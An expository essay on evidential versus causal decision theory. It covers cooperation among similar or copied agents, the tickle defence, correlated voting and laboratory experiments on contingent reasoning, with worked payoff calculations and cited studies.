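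Simulations like these can represent only some kinds of dependence exactly, but Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can approximate any continuous dependence, meaning one where a tiny change in your policy never makes the other person's policy jump. Their more direct method, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", assigns the beliefs without describing any simulations, and it works whenever the dependence has a well-defined slope. Using it, you may have to give some probability to being part of a twin or a predictor that doesn't simulate anybody. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might identify with anything that is sure to act exactly as you do, but a causal theorist who thinks she knows which room she is in has little reason to agree.

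In some cases, no reasonable self-locating beliefs can reconcile causal theory with the best policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that this happens with some sudden jumps in how others' behavior depends on yours. Suppose your twin in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma cooperates only if you are certain to cooperate, and defects if there is even one chance in a million that you will defect. Always cooperating is the best policy, but no finite number of simulated answers could reliably distinguish you from someone who defects once in a million times.

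## When the others are only partly like you

Two people who are merely similar can choose differently, so in a prisoner's dilemma between them all four outcomes are possible. Suppose again that both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and that someone who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Let $m$ be the probability that the other player chooses as you do, whichever choice you make. For an evidential theorist, cooperating is worth $3m$ and defecting is worth $m+4(1-m)=4-3m$. She should cooperate when

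$$3m>4-3m,\quad\text{or}\quad m>\tfrac23$$

A causal theorist never should, because for her defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does.

Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, give the threshold for any payoffs. If joint cooperation pays $R$, joint defection $L$, defecting alone $T$ and cooperating alone $S$, you should cooperate when

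$$m>\frac{T-S}{(T-S)+(R-L)}$$

In a prisoner's dilemma, this threshold is always between 50% and 100%, and it can be very close to 50%. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* discusses a version by David Lewis with the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, where you get $1,000 for betraying the other prisoner and $1,000,000 if the other prisoner doesn't betray you. The threshold there is 50.05%, the same as for Newcomb's predictor.

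### Matching is not enough

You can't estimate $m$ just by counting how often people like you make the same choice, because choices can match often even when neither is evidence about the other. Suppose that 90% of people cooperate and that each decides independently. Two strangers then match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), well above two thirds, but the other player will still cooperate with probability 90% if you defect.

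You need two probabilities to avoid this mistake. Let $c$ be the probability that the other player cooperates if you do, and $d$ the probability that the other cooperates if you don't. Cooperating is worth $3c$ and defecting $1+3d$, so an evidential theorist should cooperate when

$$c-d>\tfrac13$$

For the independent strangers, $c-d$ is zero.

Fischer and Savranevski's rule can lead to this mistake in repeated games. It estimates similarity as the share of earlier rounds in which both players made the same choice. If you and your opponent have both defected every time, that share is 100%, and the rule recommends cooperating. But you have never cooperated, so you can't tell from those rounds what your opponent does when you cooperate.

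Strangers have no record to go on, so they have to judge similarity from other cues. In an experiment with 504 participants, Fischer and Savranevski had pairs of people guess whether sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or from coin tosses. Each person saw six of their partner's answers, played a single game with them, and then rated how closely the partner's thinking resembled their own. The correlation between these ratings and the number of matching answers was 0.37. How someone reasons is a sensible thing to look at, but agreement about coin tosses is only indirect evidence about $c-d$. A better estimate would come from people who faced the same choice with the same evidence as you, by comparing the partners of those who cooperated with the partners of those who didn't.

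### The tickle defence

Even a real correlation across people may disappear once you know your own motives. Suppose half of all players are trusting and cooperate 90% of the time, while the other half are wary and cooperate 10% of the time. You always play someone of your own kind, and players of the same kind choose independently.

| What you know about yourself | Other cooperates if you do | Other cooperates if you don't | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
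|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 18% | 2.46 | 1.54 |
| You are trusting | 90% | 90% | 2.70 | 3.70 |
| You are wary | 10% | 10% | 0.30 | 1.30 |

If you don't know which kind of agent you are, cooperating is evidence that you and the other agent are both the kind that cooperates. If you already know, your choice gives you no further evidence about the other agent, so an evidential decision theorist will defect, as a causal decision theorist would.

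This is the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells used to explain why an evidential theorist may smoke once she has noticed her craving. The name comes from an imaginary tickle in your little finger that you feel only if the million is in the box. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. Eells assumed that a common cause can influence your choice only through your beliefs and desires. Let $T$ now be a full description of these. Once you know $T$, the cause tells you nothing more about your choice, and because independence works in both directions, your choice tells you nothing more about the cause. For each state $s$ and act $a$,

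$$P(s\mid a,T)=P(s\mid T)$$

The probability sum is then zero, so an evidential theorist can use the difference-making rule.

The defence requires a lot of self-knowledge. In the example above, an evidential theorist should still cooperate unless she is more than about 92% sure which kind of player she is. With Lewis's payoffs, where she should cooperate if $c-d$ is above 0.001, she would have to be more than 99.98% sure before she betrayed the other prisoner.

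Lewis accepted that the defence works for fully rational people who know their own minds, but thought that decision theory should advise everyone else too. Huttegger (*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, 2023) replies that we should compare the theories at their best, and models how someone could acquire the necessary self-knowledge by deliberating. As she reflects on Newcomb's problem, she moves towards whichever option currently looks better, while her growing knowledge of her own attitudes weakens the link between her choice and the prediction. She may lean towards one box at first, then turn back towards two once the link is weak enough, even if it hasn't vanished. Khan finds that the method is less reliable in Death in Damascus, where the result can depend on exactly how the link weakens.

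Huttegger grants that the link can remain if something other than your beliefs, desires and decision rule influences your choice, and regards this as a failure to be fully effective as an agent. That may be so, but the failure is very common, since most people have been surprised by their own decisions.

The link can also remain when nothing is wrong with you. According to Khan, Eells set aside the possibility that the common cause affects how you get from your beliefs and desires to a decision. For identical copies, the link comes from that step. You may know everything you want and believe and still not have worked out what to do, and your copy will reach whatever answer you reach. The tickle defence is therefore weaker when people reason alike than when they want the same things.

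### Similar deciders

In Psy-Kosh's charity game, where there is one decider after heads and nine after tails, two separate probabilities matter again. Suppose you have learned that you are a decider, so tails is 90% likely. Let $P$ be the probability that all the other deciders would say yea after tails if you did, and $Q$ the probability that they would all say nay if you did. The expected donations are

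$$\text{yea: }10+900P\qquad\text{nay: }70+630Q$$

so yea is better when

$$900P-630Q>60$$

The 60 on the right comes from the 10% chance that you are the only decider, when nay raises $600 more.

| The other deciders | $P$ | $Q$ | Yea | Nay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of you | 1 | 1 | $910 | $700 |
| Certain to say yea | 1 | 0 | $910 | $70 |
| Certain to say nay | 0 | 1 | $10 | $700 |
| Each tossing a fair coin | 1/256 | 1/256 | $13.52 | $72.46 |

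When the others' answers are fixed, the inequality correctly favors answering as they do. When the others are copies of you, it leaves out the games in which the experimenter doesn't pick you, so it favors yea, which is the wrong policy.

With partial similarity, the mistake depends on how likely the others are to be copies. Suppose that with probability $r$ they are copies of you, and otherwise they will say yea whatever you do. Then $P=1$ and $Q=r$, and the inequality favours yea for every value of $r$. Now compare the two answers before the toss. If the others are set on yea, planning to join them raises $420 more than planning to say nay. If they are copies, planning yea raises $150 less ($550 instead of $700). Yea is the better plan only when

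$$420(1-r)-150r>0$$

which means that $r$ must be below about 74%. A small chance that the others are copies therefore doesn't justify abandoning the answer you expect from everyone else, but a large chance does.

### Voting in a large election

Similarity between strangers could matter most in a national election, where millions of people face the same choice at once. The probability that your vote is decisive affects whether you should vote, since going to the polls takes time and effort even when your vote changes nothing, but it doesn't affect which way you should vote.

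Lane (2025), in *Expert Disagreement and the Duty to Vote*, describes an argument, going back to the political scientist Anthony Downs in 1957, in which the probability that one vote decides an election is "vanishingly small". The usual causal reply, which Barnett presents, is that the result affects millions of people, so the stakes may be large enough to make up for the tiny chance. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites an optimistic estimate of one in ten million for a voter in a closely contested American state. Suppose, with invented stakes, that the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. At those odds, one vote is worth $3,000 to the country on average, which easily justifies a trip that costs $50, but it is worth only a thousandth of a cent to a voter who counts just her own $100.

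The causal argument is much weaker in a safe state. In 2020, forecasters gave Joe Biden more than a 99% chance of winning New Jersey and predicted he would get 56% to 64% of the vote. A New Jersey voter's chance of deciding the presidency was so small that even an altruist might reasonably have stayed at home.

An evidential theorist also considers what her vote indicates about other people's. As *'Rationality' of voting in elections* explains, learning that she had voted would be good news about how many similar people had voted. Shevlin's *Newcomb's Paradox of Voting* gives an extreme case, a "bellwether voter" whose decision whether to vote predicts the winner with 99% accuracy. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* relies on the more ordinary fact that people with similar backgrounds tend to vote alike. A safe-state voter's choice is therefore some evidence of how similar people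 will vote in states where the result is in doubt.

The evidence can be extremely weak and still count for a lot. Suppose there are a million people like you across the country, and their turnout will be either 60% or 62%, with equal probability. If you vote, the chance of the higher figure is 50.8%. If you stay at home, it is 48.7%. The difference of 2.1 percentage points, multiplied by the 20,000 votes at stake, comes to about 420 votes. In general, the number of extra votes is

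$$N\times\frac{\text{variance of the turnout rate}}{\text{average turnout}\times(1-\text{average turnout})}$$

where $N$ is the size of the group. The fraction is the correlation between any two members' choices, and here it is only 0.00042.

Suppose one in five of these people lives in a closely contested state, where a vote is worth $3,000, and the other votes are worth nothing. Your vote in New Jersey is then evidence of about 84 useful votes, worth $252,000. If you care about everybody's time, you should also count about 421 trips to the polls, including your own, which cost $21,050. The votes are worth more than the trips cost, so you should vote.

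The correlation matters here because some of the similar voters have a better chance of affecting the result than you do. If everyone had the same chance of being decisive, the correlation would multiply the benefits and the costs equally, and an altruist would vote in exactly the cases where the causal argument already justified voting. The correlation wouldn't give a selfish voter enough reason to vote either, since 421 votes would still be worth less than a cent to her.

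You can already partly predict from polls and past elections how people like you will behave, which makes your own vote weaker evidence about theirs. If you knew that turnout would be either 60.9% or 61.1%, your vote would be evidence of only about four others. Knowing how enthusiastic you feel could reduce that number further, by the tickle defence. But in the New Jersey example, evidence of even a tenth of one extra vote would justify your trip, so these considerations would change the decision only if they removed the correlation almost completely.

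*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* suggests that information can also strengthen the correlation, for instance if you find that you have voted for the winner in every past election. I doubt this example helps. The record includes only elections in which you voted, so it can't show whether your candidate does worse when you stay at home. The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that a voter who has always backed the loser should vote for the worse candidate.

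A better objection is that your vote may also be evidence that your opponents will turn out. A plan to redistribute wealth might bring both you and people who hate the idea to the polls. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* concedes that if your vote indicated equal numbers of extra votes on both sides, you would have no more reason to vote under evidential theory than under causal theory. You would have less if you also counted the time all those extra voters spent casting votes that cancelled out.

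According to the paper, the two sides are unlikely to balance exactly. But voting can stop being worth the total cost even if they don't. With the figures above, and opponents spread across the states in the same way, this happens once your vote is evidence of about 85 extra opponents for every 100 extra supporters. So your reason for hesitating matters a great deal. If you are unsure whether your candidate is inspiring enough, your decision is mainly evidence about that candidate's other supporters. If you are unsure whether to go out in the rain, it is probably raining on your opponents too, so your decision is also evidence about them.

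## What people do in experiments

Economists have staged elections and jury trials in laboratories, and at first sight people vote much as the difference-making rule recommends. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, found that uninformed voters often abstain and leave the choice to voters who know more. When partisan votes favored one side, uninformed independents voted to offset them, though not fully. Turnout and margins of victory were close to the theory's predictions. Many of Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey's jurors voted to convict against their own signals under unanimity, but jurors didn't do so under majority rule, which the theory also predicts.

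But people can cast these votes without reasoning about when their vote matters. Under unanimity, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, so a juror might vote to convict because she doesn't want the verdict to depend on her. An uninformed voter might abstain because he thinks it proper to leave the decision to experts. Almost any vote is also the best reply to some expectation about the other votes, so it is hard to call a vote mistaken without knowing what the voter expected. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, tried several variations on the jury game. In most of them, many subjects voted as though they had worked out when their votes would be decisive, but they largely failed to do so in one, perhaps because the other jurors' strategies were counterintuitive.

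### Votes cast before and after seeing the others

Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, avoided these problems by replacing the other voters with computers. A jar holds ten balls, and the participant knows how many are red and how many are blue. The experimenters draw one without showing it to her. Two computers see the ball and vote on its colour, the participant votes too, and she wins $2 if the majority is right. She knows the computers' rule. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a stated probability, such as 50%, and otherwise votes red.

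When the ball is red, the majority is right whatever the participant does. Her vote can matter only when the ball is blue, so she should vote blue even if nine of the ten balls are red. She doesn't have to calculate any probabilities or guess anyone's motives. Voting red is a mistake in reasoning rather than a matter of taste, because a blue vote wins whenever a red vote would and sometimes when a red vote would lose.

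The experiments had 237 participants at New York University. Those in the first three rows of the table voted in 45 rounds, with different jars and rules, before the rounds that Esponda and Vespa used for these comparisons.

| Participants | What they knew when choosing | Share who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | Only the computers' rule | 22% |
| 58 people | The rule, and the results of earlier rounds | 50% |
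| 58 people | The rule and the computers' actual votes | About 75% |
| The same 58, later | Only the computers' rule | 21% |

The people in the last row had spent dozens of rounds considering cases in which the computers disagreed, and most had correctly concluded that the ball must be blue. Esponda and Vespa then asked them to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes, and only about a fifth gave the right advice. Most could learn from a disagreement that had happened but not from one they had to imagine. A lack of interest in rare events doesn't explain the difference either. The typical participant who saw the computers' votes was decisive in only seven of the first 45 rounds, yet most of this group still voted well when their vote was decisive.

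Hints helped surprisingly little. In one hint, experimenters asked people who couldn't see the votes how likely the ball was to be blue if the computers disagreed. Of the 76 people who had been voting incorrectly, 38 answered correctly, but only one of those 38 then began to vote correctly. A full written explanation helped more, raising the share of correct voters from 28% to 57% among people who had received no feedback and from 52% to 62% among those who had.

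In another version, with 61 participants, the two computers voted without any information about the ball. The participant won if at least one of the three votes matched its colour, and she knew that the computers never both voted blue. At least one computer therefore always voted red, so her vote could only make a difference if the ball was blue, and she should vote blue. Nearly two thirds of participants hadn't settled on voting blue after 40 rounds. The computers' votes were no evidence about the ball, so the difficulty can't just be in learning from what other people know.

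Even someone who imagines the decisive case may learn too little from it. In experiments on how people update their beliefs, Aina, Amelio and Bruett find that a signal seems less informative when people consider it hypothetically. A juror who imagines eleven votes to convict might therefore treat them as weaker evidence of guilt than would a juror who has just watched eleven people vote that way.

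### Taking the uncertainty away

Unlike an actual case, an imagined one adds a possibility to think about and may not happen. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, separated these two differences with a problem about buying a company. The company is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 1.5 times that to you. You can offer 20 or 120, and the owner, played by a computer, accepts any offer that at least matches the company's value to the owner.

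| | Company worth 20 | Company worth 120 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You offer 20 | 10 | 0 (no sale) | 5 |
| You offer 120 | −90 | 60 | −15 |

Offering 20 is better unless you enjoy gambling. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) reports that only about 20% of participants chose the best price given their attitude to risk. When advising others, participants who offered 120 tended to mention the possible gain of 60 but not the possible loss of 90.

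In the second version, both companies exist and your one offer goes to both owners. Offering 120 now loses 90 on one company and gains 60 on the other, for a certain loss of 30, while offering 20 makes a certain profit of 10. The sums are the same as before, but neither company is hypothetical. The share of participants who chose correctly more than doubled. The improvement is smaller if you count individual offers. In the online appendix by Martinez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, the share of offers at exactly the low value rose from 43% to 54%. By either measure, some people who could solve the problem with two actual companies had trouble when one company had two possible values.

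People in the buyer's role ignore one of the two possible values, though both matter, while people in the voting experiments fail to pick out the only case that matters. Niederle and Vespa classify both mistakes as failures of contingent thinking, meaning that someone chooses well when the description directs her to all the cases that matter, but badly when she has to find them herself.

### One choice described in two ways

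In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) applied this test to five problems with 1,164 participants. One of the problems is almost the same as the committee of three. A jar holds seven white balls and three black ones. If the ball drawn is white, both computers vote white. If it is black, one votes white and the other black, just as the partisan and the expert would. A participant who votes white has a 70% chance of winning $5, and one who votes black is certain to win it.

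Niederle and Vespa report that only about 15% of participants choose the certain win. Most vote for the colour with more balls in the jar. In the second description, the experimenters explain that the computers' colour stands if the computers agree, and ask the participant how she wants to vote if they disagree. She still votes before learning anything, and the prizes and probabilities are the same. The share of correct votes rises to 54%, so for about 40% of people the obstacle was finding the relevant case. It can't be the only obstacle, because 46% still voted incorrectly.

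The two descriptions are more useful when someone might have a considered reason to break the rule. Another of the five problems comes from Daniel Ellsberg. A jar holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. You first choose between winning $10 if a ball drawn from the jar is red or blue and winning $10 if it is yellow or blue. You then choose between $10 if it is red and $10 if it is yellow. In each choice, a blue ball pays the same under both options, so Savage's postulate P2 says you should prefer red both times or yellow both times. With the usual description, 57.7% of participants broke this rule. Most of them chose yellow or blue the first time and red the second, perhaps because they knew the exact odds of those two options.

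Violations of P2 fell by about half under the second description, which states what a blue ball pays and then asks which option people want if the ball is red or yellow. Some people may reject P2 because they dislike unknown odds, but they can reject it just as easily under this description. The drop therefore suggests that much of the apparent disagreement with P2 comes from not seeing how the choice divides into cases. The remaining violations could be real disagreement or some other mistake.

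In Allais's problem, by contrast, 19.1% of participants violated P2 under the usual description. The overall rate was similar under the second description because about as many people started violating P2 as stopped.

Between 20% and 72% of people who answered under both descriptions gave inconsistent answers, depending on the problem. Some of this inconsistency is probably carelessness, since people asked the same question twice don't always give the same answer. But carelessness alone wouldn't explain why most of the changes in four of the five problems were towards consistency.

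Esponda and Vespa also tried telling people when their choice would matter without asking them to choose for that case. This produced no statistically significant improvement. They tested only 71 people on two of the problems, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result fits the earlier failure of hints. Knowing that only some cases count is apparently not enough to get people to imagine being in one of them.

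Niederle and Vespa say that nobody has yet directly tested whether people would want to follow the rule if they understood it. In the committee problem, it seems almost certain that they would, because few people would choose a 70% chance of $5 over a certain $5. The lack of a test matters more for Ellsberg's and Allais's problems, where the answer is less obvious.

### Choosing what would be good news

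The participants in all of these experiments faced computers or balls, and their own choices gave them no evidence about what those would do. Other experiments examine whether people act as though their choices were evidence. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) first reports an experiment in which 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. The experimenters led some students to believe that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a long life, and led others to believe that tolerating it for less time was. The students' tolerance tended to change in the direction they had been led to link with a long life, although how long they kept an arm in cold water wouldn't affect how long they lived.

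The second experiment was about voting. Participants read one of two theories about what would decide an election. In the first, the result depended on whether each party's own supporters turned out, so a supporter who voted had some evidence that others like her would vote too. In the second, the result depended on people with no party, so a supporter's vote was no evidence about the result. Participants who read the first theory were more likely to say they would vote. A single vote has the same effect under both theories and differs only in what it indicates, so a failure to notice when one's vote is decisive can't explain the difference between the groups.

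Quattrone and Tversky call this the voter's illusion, which is the right name if people think they are causing others to vote. An evidential theorist could accept the same behaviour without the illusion, by treating the vote as evidence of what others will do and not as an influence on them. The behaviour in the cold-water experiment is harder to defend. A student who knows that she is keeping her arm in the water to get a good result already has an explanation for her endurance, so by the tickle defence it is no evidence about her health. She gets the good news only if she doesn't notice her own motive. Many evidential theorists would therefore advise against behaving this way.

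### Cooperating when the other move is unknown

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, studied the prisoner's dilemma. Many of their subjects defected when they knew that the other player had defected, and also when they knew that the other player had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know. Suppose a fraction $x$ of players cooperate with a known cooperator and a fraction $y$ with a known defector. If players who don't know the other's move think through both cases and weigh them by a probability $w$ that the other cooperates, you would expect about

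$$wx+(1-w)y$$

of them to cooperate. This always lies between $x$ and $y$. The actual rate was higher than both.

Shafir and Tversky conclude that people often fail to think through each possible case when they don't know which one they are in, and they explain choices in Newcomb's problem the same way. But an evidential theorist playing someone similar would produce this pattern deliberately. When she doesn't know the other player's move, her choice may be evidence of it. With the payoffs used earlier for near-copies, she should cooperate if doing so raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than a third. Once she knows the other player's move, her choice can't change that probability, so she should defect. Jeffrey's version of the sure-thing principle doesn't apply here, because it covers only states that are independent of the acts.

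The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish people who overlooked the two cases from people who saw them but disagreed with ignoring the link between the players. Rachel Croson's later work somewhat supports the first explanation. When she asked players to predict the other's move before choosing, they cooperated much less often. Niederle and Vespa take this to show that people don't normally condition on the other player's choice unless something prompts them to. I find it less decisive, because making a prediction also encourages players to treat the other's move as settled, which an evidential theorist says they shouldn't do. In some other games, asking for predictions had no detectable effect on how people played.

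A better test would vary how similar the players are. If people cooperate because they treat their own choice as evidence of what the other player will choose, they should stop when they learn that the other player will toss a coin. If they have failed to think through the cases, the coin should make less difference.

A companion paper, Tversky and Shafir's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), avoids this ambiguity because people's choices in it are not evidence about the uncertain event. It found that people may hold back from an option when they don't know whether an event has happened, even if they would accept the option knowing that it had and also knowing that it hadn't. In one problem, a student is offered a holiday around the time of an exam. Many people would buy it after a pass and many after a fail, but before the result came out they would rather pay a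 fee to keep the offer open. The proposed explanation is that a pass and a fail give different reasons for going, and neither reason applies until the result is known. In the other problem, people would play a second gamble after winning or losing the first, but were less willing if they didn't yet know the first result.

Only one of these results has held up well. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, closely repeated both problems with 890 people recruited online. In the holiday problem, the strength of the effect, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.30, compared with 0.22 in Tversky and Shafir's original study. The gambling result didn't replicate, and Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, mention earlier difficulties reproducing it. The holiday problem remains good evidence that people don't always reason case by case,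 but the gambling problem shouldn't be given much weight. Neither paper tests the result for the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why success with computers doesn't settle the case of copies

In the laboratory version of the committee, the difference-making rule, an advance plan, causal theory and evidential theory all lead to a vote for black. In their first study, Esponda and Vespa did not try to find out which argument the successful voters had used, and noted that several were equivalent. The arguments are not equivalent for copies in green rooms: a copy who expects the others to say yes, and supposes that her answer is decisive, will say yes, while a copy who compares policies will say no. Correct votes in the laboratory therefore don't show which answer a person would give in a green room.

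The computers in these experiments follow the same rule whatever the participant does, which makes the experiments clear but also unlike the problem of copies. An auction experiment by Asen Ivanov, Dan Levin and Muriel Niederle came closer to having people play against themselves. Two bidders each learned a private number, and the prize was worth the higher of the two numbers. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. Many participants bid above their own number. If the other bidder never bids below theirs, doing this can win extra auctions only at a price equal to or above the prize's value.

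In the second phase, each participant bid against a computer that used the participant's own bids from the first phase. Many overbid by about as much as before. As Niederle and Vespa observe, this makes it unlikely that they had simply misjudged their opponents. But the computer's bids were already fixed, so changing a bid in the second phase didn't change the opponent's bid and wasn't evidence that it was different. A copy who changes her mind, however, should expect the other copy to have done the same.

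An experimenter could link the answers by using one participant's current answer for every player. The participant would then cause all the answers, so causal and evidential theorists would both choose the best common answer. Copies, by contrast, are linked although neither influences the other. People who correctly identify every relevant case can still disagree about whether that link should count, so skill at identifying cases can't settle the disagreement.

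More of that skill could leave a group worse off. If the four uninformed members of the committee of five vote for the more likely option, as most participants in the laboratory do, the committee is right 70% of the time. If each of the four expects the others to do that, with occasional mistakes, and votes as though their own vote will decide the result, all four vote B and the committee is right only 30% of the time.
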